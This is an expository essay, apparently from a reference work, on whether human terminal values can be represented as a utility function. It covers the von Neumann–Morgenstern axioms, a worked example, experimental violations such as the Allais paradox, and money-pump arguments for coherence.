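# Whether Human Terminal Values Can Be Written as a Utility Function

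## Utility functions and terminal values

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected number. The expected number is the average of the outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use utility functions to explain why people buy insurance, and some moral philosophers use them to say what people ought to bring about. There is a much older and less settled question about whether the things people care about most fit this form.

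Ruth wants a long life and close friends. She can easily say that ninety years among friends would be better than sixty years without any. If asked how many points a friendship or an extra decade is worth, she would probably wonder what the points measure. Yet she may one day need something like an answer, for instance if a treatment abroad would lengthen her life but mean losing most of her friends.

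Until the early twentieth century, the usual view was that utility measured a quantity in the mind, often pleasure. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes how economists known as ordinalists, such as Vilfredo Pareto, attacked this view. They argued that choices are the only firm evidence about what people want, and that choices reveal only an order of preference. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit, and so do 100, 0 and −8. In 1926 Frank Ramsey saw that choices between gambles can also show how much more a person wants one thing than another. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

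### Ends and means

Before Ruth can assign numbers to her wants, she has to work out which of them belong in the function. A terminal value is something she values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she values for what it leads to, like a bus ticket. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with a person whose sister has pneumonia. This person wants to give her penicillin and wants her to live. English uses "want" for both, but the person would stop wanting to give her penicillin on learning that it would kill her.

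A definition in words runs into trouble quickly. Suppose a terminal value is whatever someone wants regardless of the consequences. Then saving the sister fails to qualify, because nobody would save her if the Earth fell into a black hole as a result. Yudkowsky's solution is to write the decision as a small program with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies
- a list of actions: give penicillin, withhold it
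- a utility function, which takes an outcome and returns a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies
- a probability function, which takes an action and returns the chance of each outcome: she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not

The program computes an expected utility of 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, and picks the action with the higher value. Yudkowsky assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and treats the two as separate data types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that doesn't convert between them. The black hole is then no longer a puzzle, because "Sister lives, Earth destroyed" is just another outcome, with its own very low utility.

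Penicillin does not appear in the utility function. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, so someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting it without any change in their utility function. This suggests a test: if learning about something's consequences could make a person stop valuing it, the value was instrumental. People find this test hard to apply to themselves. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may need a moment to notice that less crime is itself only a means to people being alive and happy. Ruth has the same difficulty telling whether she wants her ninety years for themselves or only for the time they would give her with friends.

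### The four axioms and the theorem

Write A ≻ B when Ruth prefers A to B, A ∼ B when she finds them equally good, and A ≿ B when one or the other holds. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and pA + (1 − p)C stands for the prospect that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, in the four-axiom version that Abram Demski gives, are these:

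- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ∼ B. Ruth always has a view, even if the view is that it makes no difference.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the thing in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference alone.

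Schwarz lists a fifth condition, that Ruth cares about the final chance of each outcome and is indifferent to how many coin tosses produce it. The definition of a prospect used here already includes this condition.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function U such that the person prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected U. Such preferences are called coherent, but they need not be sensible. Someone who wanted as much toothache as possible, and chose gambles accordingly, would have coherent preferences.

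Why it holds is easiest to see with a finite list of outcomes, of which b is the best and w the worst, and Ruth prefers b to w. By independence, she prefers a larger chance of b (with w otherwise) to a smaller one. By continuity, every outcome x on the list is exactly as good as some gamble between b and w, and only one gamble can do the job, because any other would have a larger or smaller chance of b. Let U(x) be the chance of b in that gamble. Now take a complicated prospect, with probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on of outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃. Independence allows Ruth to swap each outcome for its matching gamble without making the prospect better or worse. After all the swaps nothing remains except b and w, and the total chance of b is

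q₁U(x₁) + q₂U(x₂) + q₃U(x₃) + …

which is the prospect's expected utility. So every prospect, however messy, is as good as a simple gamble on b, and the one with the higher expected utility is the gamble with the better odds. Completeness and transitivity do the quieter work of letting her compare any two prospects through this chain of equivalents.

The points that puzzled Ruth turn out to be probabilities, or probabilities in disguise.

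### Finding Ruth's numbers

Ruth ranks three possible lives. The best, ninety years with close friends, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, sixty years without friends, gets 0. To find the utility of the middle life, sixty years with close friends, we offer her a choice between that life for certain and a gamble with some chance of the best life and otherwise the worst. She keeps the certain life when the chance of the best is 50%, and takes the gamble when it is 90%. If she is indifferent at 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so sixty years with close friends gets 0.7.

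Suppose the same procedure gives a fourth life, ninety years without friends, a utility of 0.2. A utility of 0, the same as for the short friendless life, would have been a sign that Ruth wanted the extra years only as a means to more friendship.

Nothing forced the choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends. Multiply every number by 100 and subtract 20, and the new scale does the same work:

| Life | First scale | Second scale |
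|---|---|---|
| Ninety years, close friends | 1 | 80 |
| Sixty years, close friends | 0.7 | 50 |
| Ninety years, no friends | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sixty years, no friends | 0 | −20 |

On the second scale the 70% gamble is worth 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20) = 50, which again matches the middle life. The same is true for any positive multiplier a and any added constant c. The probabilities in a prospect sum to one, so its expected utility changes from E to aE + c, and the order of prospects stays the same. No other change is allowed, because once the two ends of the scale have numbers, the matching gambles determine the rest.

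Schwarz compares this with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different units. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, since the same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Likewise, it is meaningless to call Ruth's long friendless life worthless because the second scale gives it a zero, or to call the short life with friends three and a half times as good because the first scale gives it 0.7 against 0.2. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the ratio between differences stays the same on every scale. The step from the long friendless life to the short one with friends is 0.5 on one scale and 50 on the other, and the step from there to the best life is 0.3 or 30. The ratio of the first step to the second is a fact about Ruth, because it is five thirds on both scales.

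The values in the table also aren't additive. Friends alone raise the utility of the worst life by 0.7 and extra years alone raise it by 0.2, but the two together raise it by 1 rather than 0.9, because Ruth gets more out of the extra years if she has company. This is coherent, since a person can have a utility function without assigning a separate number to each thing they value, although separate numbers would make the function far easier to write down. In *Separability*, another chapter of his book, Schwarz points out that ten things that may each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, each of which needs its own number unless the function has some simplifying structure. If values simply add, ten numbers are enough, one for each thing's presence, with absence counting as zero. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 when a complete and transitive ranking of sure outcomes allows values to be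 added in this way. If at least three attributes matter, it does so exactly when the person's ranking of options that differ in some respects never depends on the respects they share. Infinite cases also require a technical condition.

### A ranking that no number can capture

Suppose Ruth had instead insisted that friendship always comes first. She would then prefer the slightest improvement in friendship to any number of extra years, and years would matter only when two options were equal in friendship. This is called lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

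The ranking is complete, because for any two lives either one has better friendships, or the friendships match and the years decide. It is also transitive, but it violates continuity. Ruth now ranks sixty years with friends above ninety years without, and ninety without above sixty without. For a utility function to exist, some gamble between the two short lives must be exactly as good as the long friendless one. If the gamble's chance of friends is zero, it is the same as the short friendless life, which is worse. If the chance is above zero, even one in a billion, a person who puts friendship first in gambles too must prefer the gamble, because the long friendless life has no chance of friendship. So no gamble matches the long friendless life. Schwarz describes the opposite case, a chooser who prefers the middle option to every gamble between the extremes, and von Neumann's method can't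 assign the middle option a number there either.

Ruth could number the four lives in order, even if averaging those numbers misrepresented her preferences between gambles. She cannot number lives this way when friendship and years both vary continuously. Each degree of friendship would have a gap between the number for sixty years and the number for ninety. These gaps cannot overlap, because a short life with slightly better friendships has to score above a long one with slightly worse. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more degrees of friendship on a continuum than there are fractions, so no such numbering exists. She could still describe her ranking with a pair of numbers for each life, one for friendship and one for years.

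It is unclear how many people have priorities like this. Ruth would have to accept sixty years of life instead of a certain ninety for a one-in-a-billion chance of having friends. Many people who say that one value absolutely outranks another would presumably hesitate to make that trade, which suggests they mean only that the first value is far more important than the second.

### Three ways of having a utility function

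The claim that people have utility functions can mean that they behave as if they were maximising something, that they hold an explicit function and consult it, or that their preferences would fit a function after enough information and reflection. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The as-if claim is closest to the theorem, and without further restrictions it is nearly empty. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground. The twitching maximises a utility function that assigns its highest value, 1, to the creature doing exactly what it does in each situation. Rohin Shah built an argument about AI systems on this observation, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out in steps: any behaviour maximises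 some utility function, and some behaviour is not directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment accepts the logic but objects that the argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The trick works because nobody has specified what may count as an outcome. Thoma shows how the same freedom can leave the axioms unable to rule out any preferences. Say Ruth prefers Leeds to Hull, Hull to York, and York to Leeds. These preferences violate transitivity. But if we treat "Leeds when the alternative was Hull" and "Leeds when the alternative was York" as different outcomes, they form a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom. John Broome's remedy, as Thoma reports it, is to count two outcomes as different only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit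 would count them as different only if they differ in some quality the person cares about. Under either rule, the axioms can again exclude some preferences, but somebody must first decide which differences matter, and that decision is a judgement about values.

If outcomes may mention only years and friends, Ruth's answers could fail to fit any utility function, and experiments have found people breaking the axioms in regular ways. Thoma notes that even if Ruth satisfies the axioms, the theorem shows only that she can be described as maximising expected utility, and other descriptions may fit her equally well. Philosophers disagree about what these utilities are. Buchak, in *Decision Theory* (an essay that shares its title with Thoma's), separates two disputes: whether preferences define utility or merely reveal it, and whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as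 strength of desire. Someone who breaks an axiom has no utilities if they are just a convenient summary of preferences, but if utilities measure desire, that person still has them and acts on them poorly.

Almost nobody defends the claim that people hold an explicit utility function. A contributor to LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence, argued that humans have no utility function in either the as-if or the explicit sense, because their choices are too inconsistent to fit one and they have not worked out what they want well enough to hold one explicitly. *Against utility functions*, from the same forum, went further and urged people to stop using the term in human ethics. It argued that the theorem hides assumptions people constantly violate, such as knowing probabilities to any precision and making a single plan at the beginning of time. A commenter replied that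 these requirements fall on an agent that calculates with an explicit function and are not part of the theorem or the idea of a utility function. The commenter is right about the mathematics, but a person trying to live by an explicit function would have to do the calculating, so the objection still counts against the explicit claim.

The contributor who denied that humans have a utility function also doubted that they have terminal values, citing personal experience. About two years earlier, freedom from authority had felt like a terminal value to the contributor, and people who disagreed seemed to have something wrong with them that reasoning could not fix. Argument and experience then changed the mind of the contributor, who even came to see a certain beauty in deferring to a strong leader. The contributor concluded that if freedom from authority had been a terminal value, the term had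 lost most of its meaning, and if it had not been, it was unclear whether anything else would qualify.

The case is weaker than it looks, because the value may have been instrumental all along and only felt terminal. When asked what had been persuasive, the writer mentioned, among other things, trying to run a local meetup and discovering how well central decision-making works. That is a fact about consequences, and on Yudkowsky's scheme such facts can change only instrumental values. Other items on the writer's list fit this reading less well, such as noticing the suspect origins of the old belief and coming to see an aesthetic value in leading and following. "Terminal" can also mean either that a value derives from nothing further or that no argument can change it, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. A value might be terminal in the first sense and still change under reflection. The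 story does show that feeling a value is terminal is poor evidence that it is, which is a problem for anyone hoping to write down a utility function by asking people what they ultimately care about.

One reader of the post argued that everyone has a utility function, because something determines how each person acts, and that something is the function. The same argument would give the twitching creature a utility function.

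The same writer was undecided on the remaining, idealised claim that a finished moral theory would be a utility function. Unlike the unrestricted as-if claim, this one could be false. It implies that if Ruth thought for long enough, her circular preferences would become consistent, the gaps in her preferences would be filled, and any absolute priorities would become very large ratios. This is hard to check because nobody has finished thinking. A defender also has to explain why she ought to want her preferences to come out that way, which arguments that it is irrational to break the axioms are meant to do.

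Such a function may not exist for Ruth or for anyone. If it does, the table leaves several of its properties open. The number for a life might keep rising with more years and friendships, or it might level off below some maximum. A friendship forty years away might count as much as one today, or less. It is also unclear whether anything makes 0.7 a better answer than 0.6, or whether the number is arbitrary and Ruth could just as well have had another.

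## How people's choices depart from the axioms

Ruth's answers about her four lives happened to fit the axioms. Since the 1950s, experimenters have asked thousands of people similar questions, usually about money, and many have given answers that no utility function fits.

### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais, a French economist, published the best-known case in 1953. In its usual modern form it consists of two choices:

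- $1 million for certain (A), or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (B)
- an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing (C), or a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing (D)

Many people choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees them a prize. With either C or D they will probably win nothing, so they may as well try for D's larger prize.

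Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring A to B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0)

Preferring D to C means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1)

So 0.11 u(1) would have to be both larger and smaller than the same number. This contradiction arises for any u, so supposing that these people are very cautious, or that a fifth million means little to them, doesn't remove it.

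Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, made the conflict easier to see by treating the options as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. On the other 89 tickets, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. The independence axiom therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to also prefer C to D. Economists call this part of the axiom branch independence. It says that if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both should not change which gamble a person prefers.

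How often people break the rule depends a good deal on the prizes. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) tested a version with hypothetical prizes of about 2,400 Israeli pounds, and 61% of respondents showed Allais's pattern. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) collected 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one, and to reverse when the risky options split their chances evenly between the best and worst prizes.

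People still violate the axioms when prizes are smaller and real. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used gambles paying up to $30. Of the people who said they wanted to follow branch independence, 24% broke it on the single question that tested it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) offered prizes up to €60 and found that 40% of 237 people broke it on at least one of two occasions. Both teams chose gambles that were likely to produce violations, so these figures don't show how often people break the axiom in everyday life.

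### Choosing and pricing

A person can also choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. For example, a safe bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while a long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs like this in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). Of their 173 subjects, 73% put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

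The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that preference reversal was a product of careless experimenting and tried to eliminate it. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they paid people according to their answers. People who had chosen the safe bet still priced the long shot higher 70% of the time, while people who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 13% of the time. Inattention alone would not obviously produce such an asymmetry.

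In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only about a tenth of these reversals came from circular preferences, in which a person prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safe bet. The main cause was that people overpriced the long shot, probably because they started from the $16 when asked for a dollar amount. Even irrelevant numbers can change the prices people name. This is a problem for anyone trying to find Ruth's utilities, because the method assumes that she has a single ranking that different ways of asking will all reveal.

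### Do people choose in circles?

Tversky looked for real cycles of preference in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24. Subjects saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, without figures, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win and people could choose by the prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was plain, so people could choose between those two by the chance of winning. Anyone who did both would prefer each gamble to the next one, yet prefer the last to the first.

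People sometimes violate transitivity by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Tversky screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed prone to such circular choices, and gave them each pair of options 20 times. Most of the eight showed a circle when he looked at which option they chose more often in each pair.

But a person's majority choices can form a circle even if her preferences are transitive at every moment. Suppose Ruth changes her mind from week to week about three holidays. A third of the time she ranks them Athens, Berlin, Cairo; a third of the time Berlin, Cairo, Athens; and a third of the time Cairo, Athens, Berlin. She will choose Athens over Berlin two times in three, Berlin over Cairo two times in three, and Cairo over Athens two times in three, although each of her rankings is transitive. Changes of mind can't explain every circle, because a transitive ranking can agree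 with at most two of those three preferences. If Ruth's rankings are always transitive, the three frequencies cannot add up to more than two.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober applied tests of this kind to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies. They found that much of the supposed evidence for circular preferences was consistent with people switching between transitive rankings. But the test is fairly easy to pass. Someone who had circular preferences but chose against them 35% of the time would produce frequencies adding up to 1.95 and pass.

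Researchers who pool many people's choices face the same problem. *Is Complexity the Problem* (Si, 2026) reanalyses snack-food data in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's and 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, but only 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If everyone had the same tastes and chose less consistently only when options were close in value, the last figure should be the highest. Si reproduces all three figures with a population in which everyone has a fixed, transitive ranking and some people prefer fruit snacks.

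So the evidence against transitivity is weaker than the evidence against independence. But if Ruth's ranking of the holidays changes every week, her utility function does too, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing one of these functions as hers.

### What people do when they see the conflict

Savage himself chose A and D at first. After working through the tickets, he switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If everyone who broke the axioms would do the same, the experiments would show only mistakes, and people might still have a utility function obscured by bad arithmetic and inattention. But if people understand the conflict and stand by both choices, their considered preferences also violate the axioms, so they have no utility function over those prizes.

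Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether people would revise choices that broke rules they endorsed. The 110 participants were mostly students at Ohio State University. They first read descriptions of six rules, including transitivity, independence and branch independence, in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves. Next they chose among actual gambles. Finally they saw each case where they had broken a rule they endorsed, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither. Any of these decisions could determine their pay.

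About 85% of participants endorsed each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the experimenters also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you prefer Z to X", and only about 10% accepted these. Endorsing a rule did not make people better at following it. Across the 468 violations of the genuine rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

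Those totals don't show the large differences between the rules. The table below gives the most relevant figures, including some from an online follow-up with 500 people. The few remaining cases are mixed changes.

| Rule endorsed and then broken | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
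| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

People mostly treated violations of transitivity as mistakes, but it is less clear that they saw violations of independence that way. The last two rows are nearly identical, so online participants who had endorsed the opposite of independence moved their choices towards that opposite rule as readily as others moved theirs towards independence. This suggests little respect for the axiom. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%), while those who did worse were more likely to change their choices (36%) than to drop independence (17%).

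People may have left some of the conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data separately for each rule. They also ran a new experiment with 451 people on a different rule: adding an unchosen option to a menu should not change which of the other options a person prefers. They concluded that people see violations of that rule and of transitivity as mistakes, but found no evidence of this for independence or branch independence. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation of a complicated rule even when someone points it out, in which case leaving a choice unchanged would not show that a person endorses it.

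Herweg and colleagues objected that the original design mixed sensible rules with silly ones, which could make the sensible ones look better than they are, and that it gave only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it the chance to revise. In their experiment, they left out the silly rules, called the others "choice assistants", and let everyone revisit everything. Endorsement of branch independence fell to 40%. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and obeying it, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and declined to endorse it. About a quarter of the cases clearly fit either definition, and nearly 70% of those were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity, contrary to the Ohio finding.

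One reason may be that Herweg and colleagues chose gambles in which regret gives people a motive to break the rules. In one of their problems, both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance. Otherwise they pay nothing. The first is plainly better. But the draws that pay €30 on the second gamble pay nothing on the first, so someone who takes the first may get nothing and see that the second would have paid €30.

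Whether such a person lacks a utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. Under John Broome's rule, "nothing" and "nothing, after passing up €30" are different outcomes if it is reasonable to prefer one to the other, and the person may then be coherent. Someone could defend the Allais choices the same way, since drawing the losing ticket would presumably feel much worse after turning down a certain million. Drawing these distinctions makes the list of outcomes longer, and each outcome needs its own utility.

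### Risk or difficult arithmetic

People might also misjudge gambles because evaluating them is hard. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk while keeping the arithmetic. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing, and said how much the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at any other amount.

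With lotteries, participants showed the familiar pattern of undervaluing likely gains and overvaluing unlikely ones, and did the reverse with losses. Kahneman and Tversky had explained this by supposing that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The same idea accounts for the Allais choices, because the 1% chance of nothing in B then matters more than the one-point difference between C and D. But Oprea found the pattern about 97% as strong in the mirrors, which involve no probabilities. People who showed it strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk was error.

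Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment under the same title, replied that the experiment had confused people. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the typical person valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern with lotteries. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn added that 21% of participants had valued a smaller chance of a prize above a larger chance of the same prize, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Careless answers can also produce what looks like the same pattern, because a mirror worth $2.50 is near the bottom of a price list that runs up to $25, and someone who picks a row at random will nearly always overvalue it.

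Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, pointed out that the critics had switched from means to medians. By the mean, even participants with no comprehension errors misvalued mirrors in the usual direction, and the correlation between the two versions remained. The critics' revised abstract, which Wu (2025) circulated in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, also attributes the correlation to noise. The critics' case seems stronger, because a minority of careless participants can shift a mean without changing the median, and on these price lists they would shift it in the direction Oprea observed.

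In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) studied the common ratio effect, a close relative of the Allais paradox. Someone showing this effect prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so independence requires the same answer. Across experiments with more than 4,000 people, the effect was robust when there was real risk. In the riskless versions, or mirrors, it shrank sharply when the experimenters stressed that there was no risk, or when they looked only at tasks that people had understood. This removes most of the support that mirrors gave to the error theory of this effect. It does not show that the risky choices were free of error, because the team's check for misunderstandings missed many plain mistakes in the riskless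 tasks.

Suppose complexity is to blame after all. Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, work out when a person's preferences can be represented as expected utility minus a separate charge for how complicated a gamble is. In one version the charge depends only on the number of possible prizes. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.2, and let the charge be 0 for one possible prize, 0.02 for two and 0.03 for three:

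| Option | Expected utility | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

This person chooses A and D, the pair Allais found people choosing, but has an ordinary utility function underneath. Without the charge they would choose B and D, so their mistake was choosing A, the certain million. Savage corrected his own choices differently, keeping A and giving up D. Both corrections satisfy the axioms but imply different utilities for $5 million, so even someone who agrees that the original pair was a mistake still has to decide which choice to change.

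The charge might also reflect a preference rather than a mistake. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) proposes a similar formula in which the charge can be negative, for people who enjoy complicated gambles. If someone understands complicated gambles perfectly and still dislikes them, that dislike is a preference like any other, and subtracting it would leave something the person cares about out of the utility function.

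## Whether incoherent preferences are irrational

Suppose Ruth understands how her preferences break one of the axioms and is happy to leave them as they are. The best-known argument that she is making a mistake is that a trader could take her money through a money pump, a series of exchanges each of which she would accept.

### Trading in a circle

As before, Ruth prefers a weekend in Leeds to one in Hull, Hull to York, and York to Leeds. She has a free ticket to Leeds. A trader offers her York in exchange, and she accepts. He offers Hull for York, and she accepts again. Then he offers to return the Leeds ticket in exchange for Hull and £5. If she prefers Leeds to Hull at all, she would pay some sum for it, so suppose she pays the £5. She now has her original ticket and £5 less, and the trader can begin again.

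Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses arguments of this kind to defend all four axioms, but he accepts that the simple version fails. It relies on three assumptions:

- Ruth trades whenever she prefers what the trader offers to what she has.
- She treats each offer as if it were the last and does not look ahead.
- She cannot commit herself to a plan.

Her preferences must also stay the same throughout, so choices that reverse as a date approaches are a separate problem.

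If the trader knew something that Ruth didn't, her loss might show only that she was badly informed. So we assume she knows all the offers in advance and can work backwards from the last one. At the end she would pay £5 to exchange Hull for Leeds, so accepting Hull means ending up with Leeds and £5 less. She would rather have York, so she takes York and refuses to trade it for Hull. She has then paid nothing for a ticket she prefers to her original one.

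Gustafsson's answer, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, is to rearrange the offers so that looking ahead costs her money. Ruth again holds the Leeds ticket, and accepting any offer ends the dealing:

1. Pay £5 and keep Leeds.
2. Swap Leeds for Hull.
3. Swap Leeds for York.

She would take York if the third offer came, so the second offer is a choice between Hull and York, and she would take Hull. The first offer is therefore a choice between Hull and paying £5 to keep Leeds, and she pays. But she could have kept Leeds for free by refusing all three offers. This reasoning holds even if she would stop trusting her own judgement after an irrational choice, which would have let her escape an earlier version of the pump. With enough extra rounds, the trader could charge her more than £1 million.

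Ruth will probably never meet this trader. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats that as irrelevant, on the grounds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that circular preferences are likely to do harm. Someone who cared only about how her life went could therefore accept his argument and keep her circular preferences.

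### Keeping to a plan

Ruth could also decide at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson asks how she could refuse the third offer when she prefers York to the ticket in her hand. If making the plan stopped her preferring York, she escaped by giving up her circular preferences, and the argument has succeeded. If making the plan left her unable to accept, she had an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and the trader could make that option expensive. If she refuses because she cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks she is irrational, because whatever reasons she had for the plan no longer apply.

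The remaining possibility is that she keeps to the plan even though she prefers York. Gustafsson replies that her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, so acting against them is irrational. He relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options a person can still reach should affect which choice is rational.

This reply is odd because the plan works. If Ruth keeps to it, she ends up with Leeds and loses no money, whereas choosing rationally at each step, by Gustafsson's standard, leaves her with Leeds and £5 less. It is hard to cite that loss as evidence of irrationality and then reject the policy that avoids it.

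But the plan doesn't give her what she wants either, because she turns down York by keeping Leeds. Whichever ticket she ends up with, she could have had one she prefers. This would be true even if a friend put all three tickets on a table and told her to take one. So circular preferences are a poor guide to choice even without a trader or a sequence of offers, and this seems a better objection than the lost £5.

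Transitivity excludes more than circles of this kind. As Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out, the classic pump leaves other violations untouched. Someone might be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, and so be indifferent within each pair, yet prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson's solution is to offer gambles on the roll of a die:

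| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Y | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Z | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

X is better than Y on a roll of 1 or 2, and equally good otherwise. In the same way, Y is better than Z and Z is better than X, so the preferences form a cycle that the trader can exploit. The coffee drinker could object that all three gambles give the same chances of each cup and so must be equally good. But that would mean giving up the rule that a gamble is better if it is better on some rolls and never worse, which most people would find hard to do.

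### Paying for the same odds

The pumps against violations of independence use chance as well as trade. Suppose Ruth shows the common ratio effect: she prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but when both chances are cut to a quarter, she prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of reaching a second round, where she would have an 80% chance of $4,000, so her overall chance of winning is 20%. If she reaches the second round, the trader will offer her $3,000 instead, and she knows she would accept. Her ticket therefore amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less. So she pays the trader a small fee in advance not to make the offer, even though she could refuse it for free.

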